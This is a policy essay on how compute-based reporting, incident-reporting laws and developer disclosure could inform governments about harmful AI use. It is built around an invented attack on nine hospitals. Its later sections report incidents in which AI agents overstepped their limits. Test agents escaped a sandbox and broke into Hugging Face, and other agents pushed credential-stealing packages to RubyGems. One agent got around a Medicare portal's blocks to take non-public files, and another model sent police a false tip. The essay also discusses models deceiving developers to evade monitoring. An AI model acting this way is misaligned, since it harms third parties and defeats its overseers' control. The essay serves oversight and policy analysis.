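# What governments do not know about harmful uses of AI, and how far compute-based reporting could tell them

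## What is compute-based reporting, and where did the idea come from?

Compute-based reporting is a way for governments to learn who is building and running powerful artificial intelligence. Firms that own, rent out or use large amounts of computing power, or "compute", tell a public authority who used how much of it, when, where and for what broad kind of work. They do not hand over the text, images or code that the machines processed. A US presidential order called for some reports of this kind in 2023, but the next administration withdrew it in 2025. Researchers have proposed several broader schemes. The idea appeals because governments have few independent sources of information about AI development. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, point out that advanced AI development happens largely inside private companies, and that authorities often depend on what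 those companies report about themselves.

In an invented case, intruders break into the computer networks of nine hospitals over one weekend. The attack code changes within minutes to suit each network. Analysts at the national cybersecurity agency doubt that a human team could work that fast, so they suspect AI. They do not know whether a person ordered the attack or an AI agent (software that uses a model to carry out a series of actions by itself) went beyond what its owner allowed. Either would count as a harmful use. To find out which happened, the agency needs to know whom it can ask.

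A chain of firms and people connects the factory that makes an AI chip to the hospital, and each knows a different part of the answer.

| Who | What they do | What they might know about the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Sells specialised AI chips | Who bought chips, and the delivery address |
| Data-centre owner | Houses, powers and cools the chips | Which firms occupy the building and how much power they draw |
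| Compute provider | Makes chips available to users, by renting them out or by running them for its own AI work | Which customer used how many chips, and when |
| Developer | Trains or substantially modifies a model | What the model can do |
| Deployer | Runs a model as a service or inside a product, whether or not it trained the model | Which account sent which requests, if it keeps logs |
| User | Gives the model its instructions | The purpose |
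| Victim | Suffers the result | The damage, and traces in its own systems |

The deployer would be the best source of evidence, since its logs may contain the instructions themselves. But the agency has to know which deployer to ask, and there may be no separate deployer. Some models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the parameters, the numbers that make the model work, and run it on hardware they own or rent. An attacker who does this on rented chips is also the deployer, so the nearest outsider with any records is the compute provider. If the attacker owns the chips, there is no outside provider either, and the agency has to go back to whoever sold them.

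According to Heim and colleagues, providers already hold billing records and basic technical data on how customers use the hardware. From these they can work out how much compute a job used and, probably, whether the customer was making a new model or running a finished one. They can't learn finer details, such as which data went into a model, without looking at the customer's own code and data. So the agency might get a list of customers who ran models heavily that weekend, and nearly all of them would be ordinary businesses.

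One company often appears in several rows of the table. The largest cloud firms own data centres and rent out chips, and they also develop their own models or work closely with a developer. Heim and colleagues therefore count a firm's in-house computing as compute provision too. Otherwise a company could escape a reporting duty by not listing itself as a customer.

### Compute, training and inference

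People count compute either in hours of chip use or in arithmetic steps, usually floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is a single calculation, such as adding or multiplying two numbers with decimal places. FLOP/s is a speed, the number of these operations a chip or data centre can perform per second. Readers can easily misread a regulation by confusing the two.

Training is the computation that produces a model from data. A language model starts as billions of parameters with more or less arbitrary values. The training software feeds it some text, checks how well it predicted the next word, adjusts the parameters so that the prediction would have been slightly better, and repeats this over an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that the compute used to train notable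 AI systems grew about 350 million-fold in thirteen years, doubling about every six months. Developers pay for this because larger training runs have reliably produced more capable models.

Inference is the computation that runs a finished model, with its parameters fixed, to answer a request or drive an agent. Running one copy of a large model takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while a big training run takes thousands. But across all users, inference adds up to more computation than training. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates from 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, put inference at 80 to 90 per cent of the AI workload, and Amazon's cloud business put it at 90 per cent.

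### Reports on capacity, training and inference

A compute report can cover the chips somebody has, the model somebody is making, or the models somebody is running. Different firms often know these facts.

Capacity reports cover who has the chips. A government could ask the owners of large clusters (groups of linked chips that work as one machine) to declare them, or it could ask chip makers and resellers to record each transfer in a registry. Either way, the authority learns who could run large computations, but not what they use the chips for.

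Training reports cover who is making a powerful model, and they can come from the developer or from the provider whose chips it rents. The US order of 2023 (Federal Register, 2023) set a provisional reporting threshold for clusters at a theoretical maximum of 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second, and a threshold for most models at 10<sup>26</sup> operations of training in total. A cluster exactly at the first threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, would reach the second in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. Real clusters run slower and would take longer, but a regulator with a list of clusters can already rule out most of the organisations that might be training such a model.

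Inference reports would cover who is running models at scale. This kind of report bears most directly on the hospitals, since breaking into a network with an existing model requires inference but no new training run. The early proposals developed it least. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) leaves inference outside its scheme and mentions it as a possible later tool. Sastry and colleagues are doubtful about tracking small deployments, because one user can do a great deal of inference with far less compute than training takes, and because engineers can compress a large model to run on less powerful hardware. They still think compute could help show who holds the largest inference capacity, but an attack on nine hospitals might require far less capacity than that.

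### Why compute attracts regulators

AI development needs skilled people, data, algorithms and compute. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because few firms supply it.

AI supercomputers are detectable because they are so large. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. Buildings for such machines can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars, and they need permits and a large connection to the power grid. According to the paper, somebody could still put one underground or inside another industrial plant, although nobody had yet shown this for an AI supercomputer. A more common problem is that most large data centres mainly house general-purpose machines, so a satellite photograph of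 the roof reveals little about whether a data centre is used for AI.

Compute is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can cut off a user's access, if necessary by unplugging it. A chip that is busy with one customer's job is also unavailable to the next. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm at almost no cost, and one person's use of it doesn't prevent another's. Sastry and colleagues note that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method.

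Measuring compute is even simpler. Inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, and providers already log chip-hours for billing. There is no comparable way to measure a research team's talent. The paper notes, however, that methods for measuring the compute used in a particular training run were not yet fully standard.

A few companies also dominate the supply of AI computing power. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre graphics chips, the main type of AI chip, at over 90 per cent. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Most of the data centres outside China that could train large models belonged to a few cloud providers, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. These figures are from early 2024, and Sastry and colleagues warn that the market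 could change. A summary by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Cambridge institute where some of the authors work, adds that high-end AI chips for data centres made up under 1 per cent of advanced chips in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 of all chips. A rule aimed at these chips could avoid affecting games consoles and small academic clusters.

Size and countability make a report possible and give an authority some means of checking it. Concentration limits the number of firms the authority must deal with. Excludability matters only later, if the authority wants a provider to cut someone off.

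### From monitoring to mandatory reports

The idea grew out of a milder proposal in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), which argued that governments should measure AI continuously, much as they track inflation or road traffic. Whittlestone and Clark thought AI kept surprising governments because they lacked detailed and timely information about it. Most of their proposals were for other kinds of monitoring, such as testing deployed systems for bias and robustness, following research through benchmarks and publications, and keeping a national record of concrete harms. They proposed tracking compute mainly as an early warning. For language models, they wrote, the amount of compute used in development is directly related to the potential for both good and bad effects, so governments could track where large amounts go to see which organisations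 were about to have highly capable systems.

Whittlestone and Clark suggested estimating compute from research papers, and did not ask for compulsory disclosure. In a footnote on how governments might analyse deployed systems, they also rule out privileged access to company information and limit governments to what an ordinary customer could learn. Relying on papers was reasonable while developers published freely. By 2024, as Sastry and colleagues observe, company publications often left out the exact compute used, and outsiders had only a rough sense of who had a lot of it. This loss of public information is probably part of why later proposals turned to mandatory reports, though competition with China was also a reason.

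Compute-based reporting is modelled on the "know your customer" rules in banking, which require banks to establish who their customers are so that criminals and sanctioned states cannot move money anonymously. On 25 May 2023 Microsoft published *Governing AI* (2023), a blueprint by its president, Brad Smith. Fortune (2023) reported that the company wanted a similar framework for developers of advanced AI, along with licences for the most capable models and for the data centres that train and run them. That October Egan and Heim proposed a version for compute providers, who would check the identity of customers using very large amounts of compute and report high-risk ones to the government. They were partly responding to a gap in US export controls, which had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 but still allowed Chinese companies to rent the same chips over the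 internet.

President Biden signed the first US reporting order, Executive Order 14110, on 30 October 2023. It called for developers to report on the training of the most powerful models, owners of large clusters to report the clusters' location and capacity, and cloud firms to report foreign customers' large training runs. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records that the order was rescinded on 20 January 2025 and describes a later order, number 14409, as expanding voluntary oversight without formal licensing.

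Although the order is no longer in force, the customer checks remain in export law. Under a US rule of November 2026, chip exporters should obtain records of the checks that foreign data centres make on their customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Researchers also continue to propose mandatory reports. *The Closing Window* (2026) calls for developers to report their models' capabilities, incidents and stockpiles of hardware.

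Almost all of this history concerns who is building powerful models, or which foreign companies have access to the chips. Tracing a harmful use after the event was treated as an additional benefit. Heim and colleagues list it among the things that providers' records would make possible. Sastry and colleagues suggest that regulators could work with providers to shut down an offending system and find out who deployed it, provided someone can first attribute the harmful output to a particular model. The agency in the hospital case has not yet been able to do so.

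### Observing compute and detecting harm

The case for using compute reports to guard against harmful use rests on two independent claims. The first is that governments can observe compute. This requires that providers measure it accurately, that customers cannot easily disguise or spread out their use, and that authorities receive figures they can trust. The four properties support this claim, at least for very large users.

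The other claim is that compute indicates harm. Here compute serves as a proxy, an easily measured quantity that stands in for one that is hard to measure. Sastry and colleagues consider it a good high-level proxy for the risk of general-purpose models at the frontier, but a less dependable one for narrow models, which can be dangerous in a single field on little compute. They think the connection is looser for inference than for training, because some users and requests are far more dangerous than others. None of the four properties helps with this. An hour of chip time is equally visible and countable whether it is spent on drug research or on breaking into a hospital, so an agency with a perfect record of every chip-hour in the country that weekend could still be unable to tell which ones the attacker used.

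## What does a government need to know about harmful uses of AI?

The agency investigating the nine hospital break-ins must make several decisions, each requiring different information. The most urgent is whether to warn other hospitals. For that, it needs to know how the intruders got in and which hospitals run the same software, but not who the intruders are or whether they used AI. A warning must come before the next break-in to be useful, so the agency probably has only hours to issue one.

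Stopping the attack is equally urgent and takes better evidence. Somebody has to be fairly sure which account or machines are behind it, because cutting off the wrong customer could halt an innocent company's work. Whether the intruders used AI does matter here, because a deployer or compute provider might be able to end the attack by closing a single account.

Prosecutors can take months, but they need to know who was behind the account and what that person intended. They also need the logs, so somebody has to ask the firms within days to keep them. The model's developer needs to know which version the attackers used and how they got past its safeguards. A few weeks might be soon enough for a fix, although other people can copy the method in the meantime.

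Legislators need evidence from many cases to write a rule or fund better defences. They would want to know whether such attacks are becoming more common and how much AI contributes to them. If AI mostly helps intruders find old, well-known weaknesses faster, money for updating hospital software might do more good than a rule about AI. Legislators have months or years to decide, but waiting is risky too. IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions* describes a dilemma from the International AI Safety Report, an expert review for policymakers. Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

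### Eight facts, and what a usage record can hold

Most of these decisions draw on some of the eight facts below, but a usage record could hold only a few of those facts. A usage record is the data a compute provider keeps about a customer's use, such as chip-hours, dates and the number of tokens (the short pieces of text a model processes), without the content.

| Fact | In the hospital case | Could a usage record hold it? |
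|---|---|---|
| Actor | Who gave the instructions, if anyone did | In part: the customer who pays, but not the person at the keyboard |
| Model and version | Which model wrote the attack code | Sometimes: if the provider runs the model itself, but not if the customer only rents chips |
| Capability | What that model can do | No: this comes from testing the model |
| Scale | How much the attackers ran, and against how many networks | In part: the amount of computation, but not the number of targets |
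| Purpose | Whether somebody meant to break in | Never |
| Safeguards | Which filters and limits were active | No: the developer or deployer knows this |
| Harm | What the hospitals and patients suffered | Never |
| What AI added | Whether the intruders could have managed without it | Never |

More detailed records would help identify the actor, the model and the scale of use, but not the purpose, which may be unclear even from the content of a request. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks for the most effective ways to hack a network. The user could be a criminal or a security professional looking for weaknesses to repair. It is also hard to be sure that the safeguards released with a model are still working. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download, users could disable the safety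 filter by deleting a few lines of code.

*The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) lists data that governments could request and who usually has it. Firms that host models can provide the volume of inference, including by region and industry. Firms that build applications know more about what each request is for. Harm is mostly discovered through observation outside these firms. The paper also suggests asking for counts of refused requests and closed accounts, but warns that this might give firms a reason to detect less misuse. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) says that no single organisation can see every sign of harm. It cites an analysis of cloud AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents.

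What AI added is probably the hardest fact to establish, because that means comparing the attack with the same attack done without AI. Researchers built SNAP_R, a program that posted phishing messages on Twitter, each tailored to its target. Anderljung and Hazell report that it worked much faster than a person and that, in a small experiment, people clicked on its links about as often as on the person's. In that case AI added speed but apparently not persuasiveness. There is no such experiment for the hospitals, so investigators would have to judge whether a skilled team with ordinary tools could have adapted its code to nine networks in a weekend.

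### Counting cases and counting use

Suppose police record 50 AI-assisted break-ins one year and 100 the next. AI may have become more dangerous, people may have used it more, or investigators may have started asking about it. If people used AI four times as much in the second year, the number of break-ins per use halved. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that a raw count mixes together readiness to report, the amount of use and the harm per use. To separate them, an analyst needs a denominator, which the paper calls exposure, or the opportunity for harm to occur.

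The right response depends on the trends in both exposure and harm per use. If both are growing, Mengesha and colleagues recommend urgent action. If exposure is growing but harm per use is falling, existing safeguards may be working and the government can keep watching. If fewer people are exposed but they fare worse, the government should concentrate protection on them.

There are usually no public figures for exposure. Self-driving cars are an exception. California has records of collisions and of the miles that test cars drive, so Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, could calculate incidents per mile. They had no such figures for deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, audio or video of real people. Instead, they counted the stars that users had given to eight software projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code,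 and gave older stars less weight. A star shows that somebody liked the software, but that person may never have made a deepfake with it.

Even the number of cases can be very uncertain. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public database for conversations in which AI systems encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among US users. They found two entries for 2024 and twelve for 2025, but estimated that the twelve represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Three of the twelve were composite accounts, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users, so the total depends heavily on how analysts interpret a few entries.

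Compute records could supply part of the missing denominator. Stein and colleagues list total inference volume as a coarse measure of how widely people use AI. The total would include both a hospital's appointment chatbot and an intruder's agent. It is also the wrong measure for some harms. To estimate exposure to voice-cloning fraud, for example, Mengesha and colleagues suggest combining census data on age with surveys of how often people encounter scams.

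The amount of ordinary use also affects how many alarms are false. Anderljung and Hazell cite an early OpenAI classifier that caught 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of other text. Given 10,000 emails, 100 of them AI-written, it would correctly flag 26 and wrongly flag 891, so about 97 per cent of its alarms would be false. Any signal of misuse has the same problem if misuse is rare.

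Anderljung and Hazell therefore include the ratio of misuses to uses in their test of whether a restriction is worthwhile. They multiply it by the average harm of a misuse relative to the average benefit of a use. If there is one misuse for every 10,000 uses, the harms outweigh the benefits only if the average misuse does more than 10,000 times as much harm as the average use does good. They then consider how precisely the restriction would target misuses. A restriction that barely affects ordinary users can be justified even when the benefits of use exceed the harms of misuse.

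### Five kinds of harm

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that a system for reporting harmful events has to specify which events count, what information to report, who must or may report it, and who receives it. The answers vary with the kind of harm.

The victim of a computer intrusion can often reconstruct what the intruders did, but may be unable to tell which AI model they used. Even specialists depend on AI companies for this information. According to TechInformed's *AI still can't run reliable end-to-end cyberattacks without humans, report finds*, Verizon's 2025 review of data breaches had evidence of attackers using generative AI "as reported by the AI platforms themselves".

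A government cannot wait for biological or chemical attacks to happen and then count them. It needs to know about attempts, and whether a model makes a weapon easier to produce. In 2021 two researchers altered MegaSyn, a program for designing drugs, so that it looked for toxic molecules instead of avoiding them. Anderljung and Hazell report that after a few hours on a 2015 MacBook it had listed over 40,000, some of them predicted to be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. No compute provider would have had a record of this. But to turn such a list into a weapon, somebody still has to obtain the ingredients and make the substance. A company that synthesises chemicals to order might therefore be better placed to notice an attempt than any AI firm.

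Fraud and influence operations are hard to recognise from a single message. A phishing email can read much like a marketing email, so Anderljung and Hazell doubt that a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails without hindering ordinary use. Patterns across many messages or payments reveal more. Banks can trace payments from several victims to one recipient, and social media platforms can find accounts that post the same material.

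For sexual imagery of real people or children, the main evidence is the picture. If it shows an adult, a platform also needs to know whether that person agreed to it, and often only the person can say. Copies spread quickly, so the platform needs this information within hours. It can then use a digital fingerprint of the image to find and remove further copies. Knowing which model made the picture is less urgent, but it matters for deciding what developers should filter out of their training data.

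When an agent acts beyond its authority, investigators have to find out what its owner allowed. Sidhu and colleagues say investigators need records of how people interacted with the system, what the agent did, and any changes to its task or permissions. They warn that current agents' memory systems may not support such an investigation.

| Kind of harm | Fact needed | Who holds it | How soon |
|---|---|---|---|
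| Intrusion | How the intruders got in, and who else is vulnerable | Victims and makers of the affected software | Hours |
| Intrusion | The account or machines behind the attack | Deployer or compute provider | Hours |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Signs that somebody is trying to make one | Deployer, and suppliers of materials | Hours or days, before any release |
| Biological or chemical weapons | How much the model helps beyond existing tools | Developer and expert testers | Before the model's release |
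| Fraud and influence operations | Which messages and accounts belong together | Banks, platforms and deployers | Days |
| Fraud and influence operations | How many people it reached, and their losses | Victims, banks and platforms | Months |
| Sexual imagery | Who is in the picture, and whether an adult consented | The person shown, and the platform | Hours |
| Sexual imagery | Which model made it | Deployer, or only the user if it ran on a home computer | Weeks |
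| Agents beyond their authority | What the agent is doing, and who can stop it | Deployer and owner | Minutes or hours |
| Agents beyond their authority | What its owner allowed | Owner, and the deployer's logs | Days |

Governments need some of this information sooner than legal deadlines require. Sidhu and colleagues note that EU law allows two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and California allows 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

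### Where in an attack the facts appear

Anderljung and Hazell describe a "misuse chain" in which somebody acquires the necessary capabilities, misuses them and causes harm, and other people respond. The available evidence changes along the chain.

Before the hospital attack, the intruders need a model and computing power to run it. The compute provider and the developer may already hold some of the facts at this stage, but nobody has much reason to suspect the intruders. Once they start using the model against the hospitals, any deployer's logs will also contain the attack code, while the compute provider's records will show only more chip-hours. Some of this evidence may exist before the victims notice anything, because in early 2026 AI played its largest role in the preparatory stages of cyberattacks, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities,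 Risks, and Safeguards*.

The hospitals discover the harm when their systems fail. Investigators can then try to trace the damage to an account, identify the person who used it, and find out what that person intended.

Anderljung and Hazell expect measures late in the chain to be better targeted, because they can take account of what the model produced and how someone used it. A report on compute comes near the beginning, when the least information is available. Still, they favour early restrictions where the harm would be very large and later measures would come too late, as with chemical weapons.

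They also favour early measures that preserve evidence and barely affect ordinary users. For example, a deployer can log outputs or watermark them with a hidden pattern that a detector can recognise, so that police with a warrant can later trace the source. Usage records could work similarly. Investigators would learn little from them when the provider files them, but could find them useful once they have a time or a network address to search for.

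The chain fits less well when an agent exceeds its authority, because Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as intentional. The agent's owner may have rented the chips for an ordinary purpose, leaving no harmful intent for investigators to find.

### What developers could disclose

Developers have some of the facts that usage records lack. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that companies building the most capable models share these facts under a common framework. Companies would give details of development and deployment only to governments, because competitors could exploit them. These details include current and planned training runs, the compute and data for each, what people use the model for, and usage statistics.

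Participating developers would share information on risks and harms with governments, each other and independent experts. That information covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. They would also share information on safeguards, monitoring and customer screening with the same groups.

The appendices give examples for two of the five harms. In cybersecurity, a developer would report incidents in which its model discovered new software flaws, wrote malware for illegal use or helped somebody break into a network. In biology, the developer would report how much the model improves on existing non-AI methods. That comparison would let governments judge what AI added, at least under test conditions.

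Kolt and colleagues also set out what recipients should do. A government could consult its own specialists, ask the developer for more information, run further safety tests, or recommend changes to standards such as compute thresholds, the amounts of compute above which a legal duty applies. Other developers would check their models for the same risk and update their safeguards. A government body receiving such reports would need to keep them secure, understand them, and have the authority, resources and independence to act on them.

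A legal duty to disclose test results may discourage developers from testing thoroughly. Kolt and colleagues suggest protecting firms from liability that arises from their reports, and penalising false reports. They leave open whether reports should be due on fixed dates or when a model crosses a capability or risk threshold. Developers of open-weight models can also report the models' capabilities, but probably can't tell the agency who downloaded a copy and used it to attack the hospitals.

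## What can governments see today, and what do they miss?

Part of what Kolt and colleagues proposed has since become law. California has required developers of the largest models to report certain incidents since January 2026. New York and Illinois will do the same from 1 January 2027, and the European Union imposes a similar duty. Governments also hear about harmful uses from companies that choose to publish, from victims, from journalists and from their own tests. In 2026, much of the most important news came from the companies whose models had caused the trouble, often weeks or months after the event.

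### Incident reports required by law

| Law | Status | What developers must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | The same | 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with yearly outside audits from 2028 | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
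| EU AI Act, with its code of practice | Duty since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | "Serious incidents" | Two to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act put duties only on developers, but an earlier California bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would also have covered compute providers. The California, New York and Illinois laws all apply to models above a set amount of training compute. In California, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Illinois can impose penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence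 Safety Measures Act*.

How much a government learns depends on what counts as an incident. The three states use the same definition, which has four categories (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). The first is theft of, or tampering with, a model's weights (its parameters) that results in death or injury. The second is a developer losing control of a model, with the same result. The third is a catastrophe, with more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

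A developer whose model attacked the nine hospitals might therefore not have to report the attack. A single injured patient would be enough to require a report if an agent had escaped the developer's control, but if a criminal gave the orders, the developer would probably have to report the attack only if the harm was catastrophic.

The limits of this definition became obvious in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. It had confined them to a sandbox, a closed environment without internet access, and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity. Some agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released that month, and others on a powerful unreleased model. The agents used a previously unknown software flaw to get online and then broke into Hugging Face, a public platform for open-weight models and data. Some 700 of the roughly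 1,200 agents involved joined the attack, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*.

Nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, and that the test was not designed to make them do so. They found it much harder to argue that the attack showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that California officials later said the attack fell below the reporting threshold. Arnold and Llerena object that a developer may have to investigate an incident thoroughly to learn whether the incident must be reported, although reporting is meant to produce that information.

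Even when an incident must be reported, the report can be very short. According to LawAI, the developer only has to give the date of the incident, a brief description, the reason the law covers it, and whether it arose from the company's own use of the model. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy, but brief reports on only the rarest and worst cases won't provide much.

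The most capable models are often ones that nobody outside the company can use yet. Under the one California rule aimed at these models, developers with revenue above $500 million must send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they have assessed from using their own models internally. But LawAI points out that a company only has to send the assessments it chooses to make, so a company that looks less carefully has less to disclose. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, Reason Foundation worries that such reports could become a formality.

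California may change much of this. In September Governor Gavin Newsom asked for proposals to make a range of loss-of-control incidents reportable, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The proposals, which appeared on 18 November, include wider incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that they would also cut the usual reporting deadline from 15 days to 48 hours. The proposals are not law, and legislators can introduce bills only from 7 December.

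LawAI had recommended a list of events that a developer can observe directly, such as a model getting around its developer's controls or carrying out a cyberattack by itself. The developer would have to report these events even if nobody was harmed. Such a list seems a better test than "materially increased catastrophic risk", because engineers can usually agree on whether an agent left its sandbox.

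### The European duty

The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises them. According to LawAI, legislators wrote the definition of a serious incident for AI products with specific purposes and did not adapt it when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT's release. The definition covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. The attack on Hugging Face fits none of these categories well, since "property" appears to mean physical objects.

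The Commission tries to fill this gap in its guidelines by counting serious cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. The code of practice, which developers can sign to demonstrate compliance, contains similar wording and allows five days to report such a breach. Neither document binds companies or courts. It is also unclear how far the Act covers a model that a company uses only internally and has never put on the European market. The main model in the Hugging Face attack was such a model, though GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement strengthened the case for reporting.

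OpenAI, which had signed the code, notified the AI Office of that attack. But it did not report an incident in May, when its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software registry, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. It has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian health portal in June. LawAI suggests that legal uncertainty may be part of the explanation. The victim had already made public the incident that OpenAI is known to have reported.

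Since 2 August 2026, Article 91 of the Act has also given the Commission the power to demand documents and information from a developer by a set date, and to fine companies for incorrect or misleading answers. Officials could use these powers to get a fuller account of the Hugging Face attack. The powers would help less with an incident like RubyGems, because officials would first need a reason to ask.

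### Voluntary reporting to the US government

No federal law required AI companies to report dangerous incidents when Newsom announced his order in September, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI "Kill Switch"* (2026). Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence* describes a bill by Congressman Nathaniel Moran that would require incident reports to the Department of Commerce within seven days of discovery. The federal government has otherwise relied on voluntary arrangements.

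President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. Agencies will assess the models' cyber capabilities with a classified benchmark (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order rules out compulsory licensing. Early access can show officials what a model can do, but they would still have no information on how people use it after release.

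On 29 September the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI). They agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor, and set up an independent committee of the board. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the internal teams and the auditors report to that committee. The accord might therefore help companies learn more about themselves without giving the government any information.

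Incident reporting became more concrete in October. The Super Intelligence Force, a new group of senior federal officials, said that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and assigned one of its members to design a process for this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies then published voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of agents. Developers who follow them preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, and work out what caused each incident. The practices also create channels for sharing near misses (Hoefer, 2026, *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*).

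The agencies define a "control incident" as an incident in which an agent, without instructions, takes significant actions that compromise the limits its operator has set. It counts even if nobody outside the company notices. If an attacker provoked the action, for example by hiding instructions in a web page, it is not a control incident, although the Super Intelligence Force's wider process is meant to cover it.

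Governments and researchers still have no common definition of an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus as of July 2025 and proposed a definition that covers both actual harm and near misses. The Hugging Face attack appears to be a control incident under the federal practices and is arguably a serious incident in Europe, but it did not meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. If each authority published a yearly total, the totals would count different things.

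### How late the news came in 2026

Several incidents from 2026 have dates for at least some of the steps between the event and its publication.

| Event | Developer discovered it | Government heard from the developer | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | By 30 July | Unclear | 30 July |
| An Anthropic model files 20 visa applications, May and August | By October | By October | October |
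| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal, 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 20 July | EU told after 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |
| An Anthropic model sends police a false tip, July | Late September | Early October | October |

The Australian case has the most complete record. On 18 June US time, early on 19 June in Australia, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending as part of an internal test. When Medicare's public statistics portal refused some of its requests, the agent got around the blocks and retrieved non-public files. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, during a review of old agent runs that it began after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, which runs Medicare, on 10 September.

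Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email. Up to 55 days passed before OpenAI discovered the breach, and at least 29 passed afterwards. The company attributed the delay after discovery to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that it was better to inform people even with partial information, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

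The message then moved slowly through the government. OpenAI had sent it to a public address for reporting security flaws, where staff first saw it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The prime minister's office and the national AI Safety Institute heard only on 19 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes the documents behind this timeline, which include a message from a senior official who planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything without mutual agreement. So OpenAI may not have been solely responsible for the last two weeks of delay before the public found out.

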